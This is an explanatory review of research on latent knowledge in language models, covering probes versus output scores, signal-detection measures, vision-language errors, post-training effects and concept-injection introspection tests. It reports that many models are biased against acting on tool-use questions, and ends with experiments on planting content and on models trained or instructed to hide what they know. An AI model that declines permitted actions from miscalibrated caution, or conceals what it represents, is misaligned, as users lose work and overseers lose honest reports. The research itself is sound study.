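A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states gives a higher average K than any score based on its outputs. K is the fraction of pairs, each made up of a correct and an incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scores higher. For example, Gemma 2 was asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two correct and four incorrect answers made eight pairs. Scoring each answer by the probability that Gemma would generate it ranked three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. Scoring by the probability of the word "True" when Gemma was asked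 whether an answer was right gave 0.625, and a linear probe of its internal states gave 1.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct one if it was missing, and trained the probe on separate facts. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe gave a higher K than any of three output-based scores. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

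The comparison favours the probe because, unlike the output-based scores, it was trained on labelled answers. The probe could also have learned a shortcut, favouring answers to which the model assigns high probability, since most of the correct training examples were such answers and the incorrect ones came from more random sampling.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. Favouring likely answers can't explain this result, because it would have put these correct answers near the bottom. The remaining worry is that the probe could be detecting textual differences between answers copied from a database and answers a model makes up. A classifier given only the text of the candidates could check this.

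The hidden knowledge was also hard to use. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing correct answers brought accuracy to 32.0%. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least in both cases. K counts every pair equally, including pairs in which neither answer was likely to rank first, so a large gap doesn't mean the probe can pick out the right answer.

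A better question may be enough to elicit some of this knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' answers. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when prompted with the text that preceded it in its original context. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly.

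Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because a model needed to succeed on only one of two prompts to count as encoding a fact, but on all four questions to count as knowing it. The effect of reasoning is more persuasive, because the questions stayed the same. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge which seems accessible only through a model's internals may depend on context, and that the right prompt could bring it out. If so, whether knowledge counts as latent depends partly on which questions someone has tried.

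### Knowing and saying

If a model represents one thing and reports another, its hidden states might contain a separate signal for each. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* looks for these signals using 313 solvable math problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by removing information or adding a contradiction. For each of seven models, the researchers trained a "knowledge" probe to predict whether the problem was solvable and a "verbalization" probe to predict whether the model's response treated it as solvable.

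On the measure used in the table above, the knowledge probes scored 0.66 to 0.87 and the verbalization probes scored 0.83 to 0.94. The cosine between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The directions therefore partly overlap, whereas Miao and Ungar found nearly perpendicular directions for accuracy and stated confidence. Two probes for the same property would also differ somewhat if they were trained on different samples, so the natural comparison is the angle between two knowledge probes trained on separate halves of the data.

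The researchers then warned the models that a problem might be unsolvable. For Gemma 4 31B, a mild warning changed the verbalization probe's prediction but not the knowledge probe's in 34.6% of unsolvable cases, while the reverse happened in 6.6%. Most other models showed a similar pattern, though for Llama 3.1 8B the two figures were almost equal. The researchers conclude that warnings change what models report more than what they represent internally.

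Much of this result follows from how the labels were defined. Whether a problem is solvable doesn't depend on the warning, and the researchers trained the probes on responses to all the prompts together. The knowledge probe therefore learned to ignore the warning, while the verbalization probe learned to track the response, which the warning often changed. The researchers also took the states from the response, so the verbalization probe could partly detect what the model had already written. And the "knowledge" label is the true answer, not an independent measure of what the model had worked out. The study shows that information about solvability is present while a model writes, but it gives much weaker evidence that the model holds a stable belief while its report changes.

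### How much reaches the scores

The gap between a model's states and its answer also depends on what counts as the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues, whose vision-language models gave a one-word answer about an object in a scene, also trained probes on the scores from which that word came. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

| What the probe could read | Object's colour (guessing: 12%) | Number of other objects, average error (guessing: 2.0) |
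|---|---|---|
| Best internal layer | 85% | 0.6 |
| Scores for "Yes" and "No" | 14% | 1.8 |
| Scores for a few dozen top words | 84% | 1.5 |
| The same, with only the 20 highest visible | 37% | 1.7 |

The scores for "Yes" and "No" reveal almost nothing about the object's colour, but a few dozen scores reveal nearly as much as the whole internal state. Some questions mentioned the colour, which makes it easier to recover, but the probes could also recover properties of the object that the question didn't mention. They were less able to recover information about the rest of the scene.

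Gekhman and colleagues used three output-based scores, each a single number, so a classifier trained on the full list of scores would be a harder test of whether the knowledge was hidden.

### What models see in a picture

Experiments on vision-language models most closely resemble experiments on perception, because the experimenter knows what is in the picture and can ask about it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pictures on which people had marked the region needed to answer each question. In several families of models, the early layers attended mainly to the text, while later layers attended more to the marked region than to the rest of the picture. This was true even when the answer was wrong, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often perceived the evidence.

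Attention maps can't fully support that claim. They show where a position draws information from, but a model can attend to a sign and still misread it. Eye tracking had the same limit in the radiology experiment. Averaging over a layer's attention heads can also hide differences between them. Liu and colleagues had to filter out isolated patches of strong attention in irrelevant places.

Highlighting the attended regions made the models more accurate. That fits the idea that they had failed to use information they had encoded, but highlighting could also help a model that had encoded the region poorly.

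Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, looked at the content instead. They asked two models about the colour, material or shape of an object and applied the logit lens to the hidden states for the object's part of the image. They then used a probe to predict, from the word rankings across layers, whether the right word, such as "red", was better supported than its rivals. The image came before the question, so the question could not have influenced these states. They found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

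Because probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower limit. They added noise to the object and measured how often the probe then found no evidence. They assume that it would find none at least as often when the evidence was truly missing, which gives

share of errors with evidence present ≥ 1 − (miss rate on original images / miss rate on noisy images)

For LLaVA, the probe missed the evidence in 15.6% of the original errors and, judging by the published limit, in about 69% of the noisy versions. So at most 0.156/0.69, or about 22.5%, of the errors could lack the evidence, and at least 77.5% contained it. The limit for Qwen was 61.0%.

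The assumption could fail if the probe infers a colour from the kind of object. A state that represents a stop sign may favour the word "red" without containing any information about the sign's actual colour. Noise hides the object as well as its colour, so the noisy images would not reveal this mistake. Even if a state does contain evidence for the right answer, it may contain stronger evidence for a wrong one.

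Veikherman and colleagues also tested the probe by increasing the models' attention to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The probe was therefore tracking something relevant, but about three quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence were not corrected.

Other questions need knowledge that isn't in the picture, such as where an actor was born. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted four models' errors on such questions. They first tested whether the model recognised the person or thing shown, by requiring a "yes" to the right name and a "no" to three wrong ones. (A model that recognised the subject but was reluctant to say "yes" could also fail this test.) If the model passed but answered the original question wrongly, they asked that question again with the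 name included.

On questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, the models failed to recognise the subject in 9% to 23% of cases. In another 14% to 21%, they recognised it but could answer only once they had the name. In about 37% of cases, the largest group of errors, they failed to answer correctly even with the name. Vo and colleagues call these unknown facts, but Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that a different prompt would elicit some of them.

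The share of errors that come from unused information thus depends heavily on whether the question asks about something visible in the picture, such as an object's colour, or something the model must have learned in training, such as a person's birthplace.

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced pictures with solid black images and asked nine models questions about them. Probes could tell the black images from the originals at least 99% of the time. Even so, the share of black images for which a model invented an answer ranged from 1.1% to 99.4%. Newer models varied, but Qwen3-VL almost always refused to answer.

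Hong and Quan claim only that the models' states registered the missing picture. The states did so only in a weak sense, because a black image differs from a photograph in almost every input value. For eight of the nine models, the probes were nearly perfect from the first layer, before the model could have done much processing.

Models sometimes fail to use evidence that appears in their own answers. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about pictures with several cars. On one set of pictures, each model gave a single answer at least 95.8% of the time. When told to list the candidates first, four models still committed to one answer 49% to 85% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 10% of the time. Also telling the models to check whether the question had a unique answer cut the rate to 12% or less for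 all five. The models could report what they saw but lacked a default policy for ambiguous questions.

### When a probe finds less than it seems to

A probe's score is informative only when compared with the score for guessing. Vo and colleagues' best probe for whether a model recognised the subject of a picture scored 86.7 out of 100, but random guessing scored 74.5 because most subjects were recognisable. The distinction that matters most for latent knowledge is between facts the model doesn't know and facts it can recall once it has the subject's name. On that distinction, the best probe barely beat guessing, scoring 53.5 against 49.8.

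A probe can also learn the task itself instead of finding information in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. The model doesn't represent these labels, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels. A powerful probe with low selectivity provides little evidence about the model.

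Control tasks don't detect cues in the material itself. To find cues in text, researchers need a classifier that sees only the text, like the one Choo and colleagues trained. For questions about pictures, they can remove the image. Vo and colleagues discarded any question that one of their models answered correctly with a blank white picture. They also removed yes-or-no and either-or questions, and the two steps cut their set of questions about plants and animals from 4,400 to 2,116. The maths problems need a similar check, because every unsolvable one was edited and the edits may leave traces.

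The model's answer can also reveal the label. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) trained a classifier to sort vision-language models' errors into three kinds from 24 features of their internal and final scores. It was right 68.0% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL and 79.7% for InternVL3. The model's "yes" or "no" answer alone was enough to sort 93% to 94% of these errors correctly.

The way researchers build their examples can also leak the labels. Vo and colleagues' probes scored 97.0 at distinguishing subjects that a model didn't know from subjects it could no longer recognise in a degraded picture. But every picture in the second group and none in the first had been artificially blurred, made noisy or compressed, so the probes only had to detect the damage. For this reason, they describe the result as a controlled stress test.

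### Decodable but not used

If a probe passes all these checks, the information is in the model's states, but it may still play no part in the answer. A probe can learn to read information that later components of the model don't use for that answer. The information may be a by-product of other processing, or it may be useful only for answering a different question.

Zhang asked three vision-language models whether an object was in a picture. In 68% to 91% of their errors, the logit lens ranked the correct answer first in at least one middle layer. Zhang then replaced individual states in those layers with states from questions the model had answered correctly. At the best place to intervene, this corrected none of 50 errors in one model, none of 44 in another and one of 50 in the third. Zhang concludes that the models encode the right answer but don't use it.

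The data don't establish either half of that conclusion. The middle layers favoured "yes" at least 95% of the time when the model wrongly said "no", but favoured "no" less than 5% of the time when it wrongly said "yes". Middle layers that lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows would produce this pattern, and would seem to hold the right answer whenever it was "yes".

The replacement test has a separate flaw. Zhang required the two questions in each pair to have different correct answers, to avoid supplying the model with the right answer. But there were only two possible answers, so the replacement state came from a question whose correct answer matched the model's mistake. If the model had used the answer in that state, it would have repeated the mistake, so we would expect no corrections whether or not the model used that answer.

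The effect of an intervention also depends on the token position and the layer. In a test on a small Qwen model, *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that replacing the state at the last prompt token had little effect through the middle layers and began to move the logit margin towards the right answer around layers 21 to 23 of 36. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that swapping the states at all the text positions changed at most 2% of answers in nine models, while swapping those at the image positions had most of the effect of swapping everything. A failed intervention on one token in one layer may therefore have missed the information the model was using.

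Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brain scans. In 2005 Kamitani and Tong showed that a classifier could read the angle of a striped pattern from activity in the visual cortex, although each unit of the scan covered many groups of cells with different preferred angles. Researchers still disagree about whether the classifier was detecting faint traces of those small groups or a much coarser pattern across the cortex.

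Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) reject the "decoder's dictum", which holds that if information can be decoded from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They point out that a classifier may pick up differences that the rest of the brain doesn't use. They argue that researchers should connect what they decode to behaviour, for instance by testing whether people respond faster when their brain activity lies further from the classifier's boundary between two categories. The equivalent for a language model is to test whether a probe's score predicts the logit margin from trial to trial, among cases with the same correct answer. Such a link would make it more plausible that the model uses the information, although the score and the margin could still both depend on something else, such as how easy the question is.

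## Whether the evidence is missing, misread or below threshold

Researchers can locate where information gets lost by comparing a probe's output, the logit margin and the model's answer on the same questions. If the margin separates the cases almost as well as the probe, the only fault may be a misplaced threshold. If it doesn't, something went wrong before the logits. Two studies from autumn 2026 made this comparison and found different faults.

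### A model that says yes to everything

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, some premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Their 600 arguments applied 30 logical structures to 20 subject areas. Each argument appeared once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed by a single change, usually a switch between positive and negative. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right half the time.

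A linear probe, tested each time on a logical structure left out of its training data, reached an AUC of 0.964. AUC, the ranking score that Orgad and colleagues used, is the area under the curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Here it is the chance that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one, which is also the expected proportion of correct answers in a two-alternative forced choice based on the same evidence.

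The model's own margin for YES over NO had an AUC of 0.887, so most of the information the probe could detect had reached the last step before the answer. But the answer changes to NO only when the margin falls below zero, and all 1,200 margins were above zero, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations.

Villuri and colleagues corrected this by subtracting a constant, about 2.93, from every margin. They chose the constant on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. If the two bell curves are equally wide, an AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a d′ of 1.71, which allows a maximum accuracy of about 80%, so the correction recovered nearly all the accuracy available from the margin. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required no labels, only the assumption that half the conclusions are valid. But a correction fitted to one wording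 of the question carried over only partly to other wordings.

The probe's 0.964 overstates how much logic the model had worked out. Without the premises, a probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, presumably because many of the invalid ones sounded implausible. The best evidence of reasoning comes from invalid conclusions that only swapped the roles of two things. The probe scored 0.915 on these with the premises and 0.592 without them.

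Worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the correction. With four examples, the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%. The AUC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after), so the examples mostly moved the model's threshold. Individual conclusions changed rank (the new ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the original), but the model became no better overall at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones. Letting the model reason in writing first raised accuracy to 90%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve, so written reasoning probably added information.

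Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models. Across 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). This is partly arithmetic, since a model whose margins nearly all lie on one side of zero must score about 50%. The margin's AUC is more informative. Within each model it varied two to eight times less than accuracy did, so changing the prompt mainly moved the threshold.

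### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible regimes:

| Regime | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A different threshold |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Access to internal states |
| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing that reads the existing states linearly |

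More than one explanation can apply to the same case. The 0.6B model is mostly miscalibrated on the logic task, but the probe scores 0.076 higher than the margin, which is some evidence of concealment too.

The scheme is useful only if it can return "absent", because a probe that always finds something would make every model seem to represent more than it reports. To test this, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid, proposed a final position, and asked whether it was right. Each wrong position was the correct endpoint of another ant's path, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, its margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the scheme's probe had an AUC of 0.581. The scheme found almost nothing, which is the correct result if the model could not follow the path.

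On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Converted to d′, these are about 0.31 and 0.76, so the margin had less than half the probe's sensitivity. On the logic task, it had about two thirds of the probe's sensitivity. A bad threshold therefore explains the logic results much better than the short-path results.

Larger models had almost no threshold problem on the logic task, but one of them failed in another way:

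| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free answers because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Restricting it to those two words solved the problem, and the fitted threshold gave no further improvement.

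The probe still had a small advantage in the larger models. Of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged, the probe got about 52 right. But its overall accuracy was only 1.8 points higher than the model's, or about 22 conclusions, so it must also have misjudged about 30 that the model got right. The probe therefore did not simply reveal what the model had left out.

One failure fits none of the three regimes. When the researchers asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above nearly every valid one. The margin contained almost all the information, but with the sign reversed, so no choice of threshold could correct the answers.

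### Evidence in the wrong order

Reversed evidence also appears with ordinary answer words. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models (4 to 12 billion parameters), which are trained only to predict text, with the assistants their developers made from them by post-training. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and often continues with training on preferences between answers.

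Laubrock asked each model, in German, whether a person or an AI had written a text. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper passages and 238 textbook summaries. The evidence that an AI had written a text was the log probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the two answer options.

Probes separated human from AI text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper passages and 3.70 for the summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well, so the probes may have been detecting only vocabulary and style. The models' answers reflected little of this information and were sometimes worse than chance. On the chat messages, the post-trained Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −0.80. Given one human and one AI message, it would rate the human one as more AI-like about 71% of the time.

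The answers alone are not enough to distinguish this failure from the one in the logic task. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model and text collection, the model gave the same answer to over 95% of the texts, much like the model that always said YES. But for Qwen3-8B on the chat messages, where d′ was −0.80, moving the threshold to the middle would lower accuracy from about 50% to about 34% on an equal mix of human and AI texts.

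A criterion cannot cause this because changing it adds the same amount to every text's margin. If two human texts have margins of 2 and 3 and two AI texts have margins of 0 and 1, the human texts still have the higher margins after any constant is added to all four. The AUC depends only on this order, so it does not change. A bias could reverse the order only if it differed from text to text, and it would then be part of the evidence rather than a criterion.

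The argument needs care when d′ comes from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate, because the usual formula assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, analysed 168,000 factual judgments by three models and found that they were not. In the instruction-tuned models, plots of z(H) against z(FA) had slopes between 0.52 and 0.63. At a slope of 0.52, one curve is nearly twice as wide as the other. Suppose the wider curve belongs to the AI texts and its centre is one unit higher. A very permissive threshold could then give a hit rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 98%. The usual formula would return a d′ of −0.44, even though AI texts score higher in 68% of pairs. Laubrock avoids this problem by calculating d′ from the AUC, as √2 × z(AUC).

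Laubrock also checked that sensitivity and criterion vary separately in these models. Telling a model that 80% of the texts came from an AI, instead of 20%, should change only the criterion. It changed the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, and in the other 24 the answers were already nearly all the same. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. The separation is therefore approximate, but good enough for large effects. The software's temperature setting, which controls how randomly it picks the next token, is less suitable for this because Cacioli found that it changed both quantities.

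A model can show negative sensitivity without having correctly identified the AI texts and then reported the opposite. A probe trained on the newspaper passages also gave reversed results on the chat messages, because features that mark AI writing in one collection mark human writing in the other. Most post-trained models treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI, but the AI chat messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. Laubrock suggests that the models apply an outdated picture of AI prose, but could not test this.

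This weakens the case for latent knowledge of authorship. The probe learned which style was the AI's from its training labels. A model could represent the difference between the styles without correctly representing which was the AI's. With 16 labelled examples in the prompt, sensitivity on the chat messages rose reliably in 8 of 11 conditions, which fits this explanation. It can't fully explain the results, though, because the post-trained versions of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-8B remained below chance even with those examples.

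### What post-training changes

On identical prompts, the post-trained model had lower sensitivity (d′) than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. The mean change was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.56 to −0.11 across the six model families. It was −0.29 when Laubrock included two more versions of the prompt. Individual comparisons were much less stable, and only 8 of the 18 showed a decrease with all three prompts.

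Nobody outside the study can repeat these tests on the same texts. The newspaper passages are confidential, the textbook summaries are under copyright, and the students have not been asked whether their messages may be published. Laubrock therefore added a test on public data, in which the models judged 748 pairs of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Here post-training had the opposite effect:

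| Model | Authorship: mean change in d′ | Negated statements: d′ of base model | Negated statements: d′ after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.61 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.44 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.45 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.36 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.10 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.06 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The highest d′ that the test could register was 4.54, and probes reached it in all six base models. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 could already judge the statements perfectly before post-training. In the other four, post-training made the answers use information that a probe could already read. (The two Gemma base models put only 18% to 32% of their probability on the words "True" and "False", so their starting values are less certain.)

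A plausible explanation for the Apertus base model's reversed answers is that they depended on whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". A probe trained on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" had apparently learned this association, because it gave reversed results on negated statements, with a d′ of −1.43. If the model's answers depended on the same association, it would call "Bokaro is not in China" false. Laubrock did not check whether the model's answers matched the probe's results on individual statements. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe worked in the right direction.

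This is stronger evidence of latent information than the authorship results, because whether a statement is true doesn't depend on a convention that varies between collections. Laubrock also tested OLMo 2 and Apertus on simple statements without the negation, and both base models judged those almost perfectly.

Post-training also changed how strongly the models reacted to the stated share of AI texts. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should add ln 16, or about 2.77, to an ideal observer's log-odds of "AI". It added between 0.18 and 1.40 for the base models, and between 3.67 and 10.93 for five of the six post-trained models, where the amount also varied from text to text. Some of this increase occurred because the models generally give more extreme scores after post-training.

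### Where the change occurs

Laubrock used two methods to locate the change inside OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. Both methods compare the base model with the version after supervised fine-tuning, by which point most of the change had happened.

The first, model stitching, runs the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of the other. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned model −0.04. Replacing the first 8 of the fine-tuned model's 32 layers with the base model's raised its d′ to 0.59, and the reverse swap lowered the base model's to −0.50. The early layers were therefore enough to produce the difference, which is surprising if post-training only adjusts how a model words its answers. But both hybrids fell outside the range of the two originals, so stitching also introduces its own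 effects. For negated statements, the repair depended mainly on layers 9 to 16.

The second method, activation patching, copies one version's internal states into the other at chosen positions in the prompt. Halfway through the network, copying the states at the summary had almost no effect on authorship judgments, but copying the states after it, at the question and the lead-in to the answer, transferred essentially the whole difference between the versions. In Apertus, copying those later states raised the fine-tuned model's score from −0.04 to 0.41.

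That suggests the representation stayed the same and the readout changed, but in the lower layers the states of the summary carried part of the difference in Apertus, though none in OLMo 2. For negated statements, the text mattered most in OLMo 2. Copying only the fine-tuned model's layer 12 states for the statement into the base model, with every other position and all later layers left as they were, produced 82% of the repair. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encoded a negated statement, and the base model's later layers could already use the better encoding. In Apertus the same exchange produced at most 23%. "Misread" is therefore a fair description of the fault in Apertus, but much of the fault in OLMo 2 was in the encoding that the later layers received. The probe did not reveal this difference because it scored perfectly on both versions.

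To see whether training data can set the direction of the readout, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments of news articles. With correct labels, d′ reached 2.18 on the newspaper passages and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chat messages. With random labels, the three values were −0.06, 0.03 and −0.21. A probe could still identify who wrote the chat messages about as well as before. The new answers followed the rule for news even where it was wrong, and across individual chat messages they had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a probe for AI-written news trained on the original base model.

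This shows that a small amount of training can point a readout in the right or wrong direction. It doesn't explain why the developers' post-training reduced sensitivity to authorship, because the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce that decline.

### Deciding whether to act

The same division applies when a model has to decide whether to do something. Dong and colleagues, who separated caution from a preference for the word "No", built 1,880 questions about using a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule gives each question a score E, the number of steps by which the tool brings the situation closer to normal. The humidifier scores +2 in the dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one, and "Yes" is correct only when E is above zero. For each model they fitted

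P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(E − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ is the score at which the fitted curve gives "Yes" and "No" equal probability. A positive τ means the model is biased against acting.

Of the 44 models tested, τ could be estimated well for 21 that answered without reasoning first, and it was positive in 18 of those. Two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters had values of +2.18 and −1.10, so size alone does not determine a model's caution. The exact values are less reliable than their signs, because in 9 of the 21 models the share of "Yes" answers never reached half at any score. A model's τ also did not predict its criterion on three of four other benchmarks. The criterion seems to depend on both the model and the type of question, which fits the finding that prompt wording moved the threshold in the logic task.

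Dong and colleagues added a vector to a model's internal states that made it more likely to say "Yes", then trained an unaltered copy to imitate the altered model. In four models, this lowered the copy's threshold for acting (its criterion) without significantly changing its sensitivity. Accuracy on the tool questions rose by one to five points. On other benchmarks, accuracy rose where the model had been too cautious and mostly fell where it had been too ready to act.

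Training on the correct answers raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points. For Gemma 3 12B, the imitation training reduced τ from 2.17 to a nearly neutral 0.30 but raised accuracy only from 59% to 61%, while training on the correct answers raised it to 83%. That model's errors therefore came mostly from weak sensitivity and only slightly from reluctance to act. Some of the gain from training on the answers may reflect the test's conventions, such as counting a tool that slightly overshoots as a "No", and the gain did not carry over to other benchmarks.

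### How much needs access to internal states?

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. This holds on their logic task, where d′ calculated from the AUCs gives the margin about 67% of the probe's sensitivity in the 0.6B model and about 90% in the 8B model. These figures are rough because the calculation assumes bell curves of equal width. Shifting a criterion doesn't require access to the model's internals either. In 19 of 20 tests by Dong and colleagues, adding a constant to the score of an answer word worked as well as altering the internal states.

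The conclusion doesn't extend to every earlier result. Gekhman and colleagues measured how often a correct answer outranked an incorrect one, which a misplaced threshold doesn't affect. Their 40% gap between the probe and the best output score must have another cause, whether knowledge that never reaches those scores or the probe's advantage from training on labelled data. The same applies to Orgad and colleagues, who also compared rankings.

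For the negated statements, the Apertus base model's margin tended to point the wrong way, while the probe was perfect. Reversing the margin's sign would give a d′ of 0.88, still far below the probe's 4.54, so the margin cannot supply most of the information the probe uses. The internal states may still be unnecessary, because the model's scores for other words may contain more of that information, as they did in the experiments by Fedzechkina and colleagues, and a better prompt might also elicit the answer. A program that counts words can classify the authorship texts without a language model.

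Both faults can occur in one model. Qwen3-8B, which both studies tested, had a margin AUC of 0.98 on the logic task and about 0.29 on the chat messages. A single figure for how much a model knows but doesn't report would therefore mean little without the task and question used to measure it.

The accounts predict different results for any new case. If the threshold is the problem, the margin should rank the cases nearly as well as the probe, and a correction fitted on some questions should fix the answers to others. If the model conceals the information, the margin's AUC should stay near 0.5 under every reasonable wording while the probe's stays high. If the readout is reversed, the margin's AUC should stay well below 0.5 when the wording and the option order change, and flipping the sign should help on new material of the same kind. If the cause is an inverted stereotype, the sign should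 also change between collections, as it did between news and chat.

The public negated statements would be a good test of these predictions on larger models, because the correct answers are certain and base models fail on them in different ways. The two probing studies only used models with up to 12 billion parameters. The threshold fault on the logic task had nearly disappeared by 4 billion parameters, but reversed evidence on authorship was still present at 12 billion.

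## Tests with planted or deliberately hidden content

In the logic and authorship tests, researchers knew the right answer but could only infer from a probe whether the model had worked it out. They can remove much of this uncertainty by planting the information themselves, either in the model's internal states while it runs or in its weights through extra training. They then know what a complete report would contain. They can also ask the same question without planting anything, to measure the false-alarm rate, which the gorilla study lacked. Other researchers train or instruct the model to hide what it already knows.

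### Concept injection

The best-known way to plant content is concept injection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested it on Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for the word "dust", Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about dust", recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and wanted to know whether it noticed any. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.

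An answer counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before using the word. The order mattered because a model that had started writing about dust could infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and never claimed an injection in 100 trials without one. The false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%. Even at 3%, d′ would be about 1.0 and the criterion about 1.4, so the answers would reflect real evidence and a strong bias against saying "yes".

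In some failures, the injected concept affected the model's answer even though the model didn't report detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

### Removing the vector before the question

In Lindsey's test the vector was still present while the model answered, so it could have pushed the model directly towards certain words. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector only while the model processed a first message and a fixed reply. They added it to layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and cached the keys and values. They then switched the vector off and asked in a second message whether the model detected an injected thought. The model could not infer the injection from its own words, because the researchers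 had written the reply in advance. Any effect on its answer had to come through the cache.

Without further information, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document that explained how a transformer could draw on its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. A greater readiness to say "yes" can't alone explain this, because the false positive rate would then be about 35% under the equal-variance formulas.

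The logit lens showed no sign of the injection until about layer 48. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% between layers 58 and 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Those last layers may remove the information, or they may favour "no" by the same amount on every trial. The AUC of the final margin would distinguish the two.

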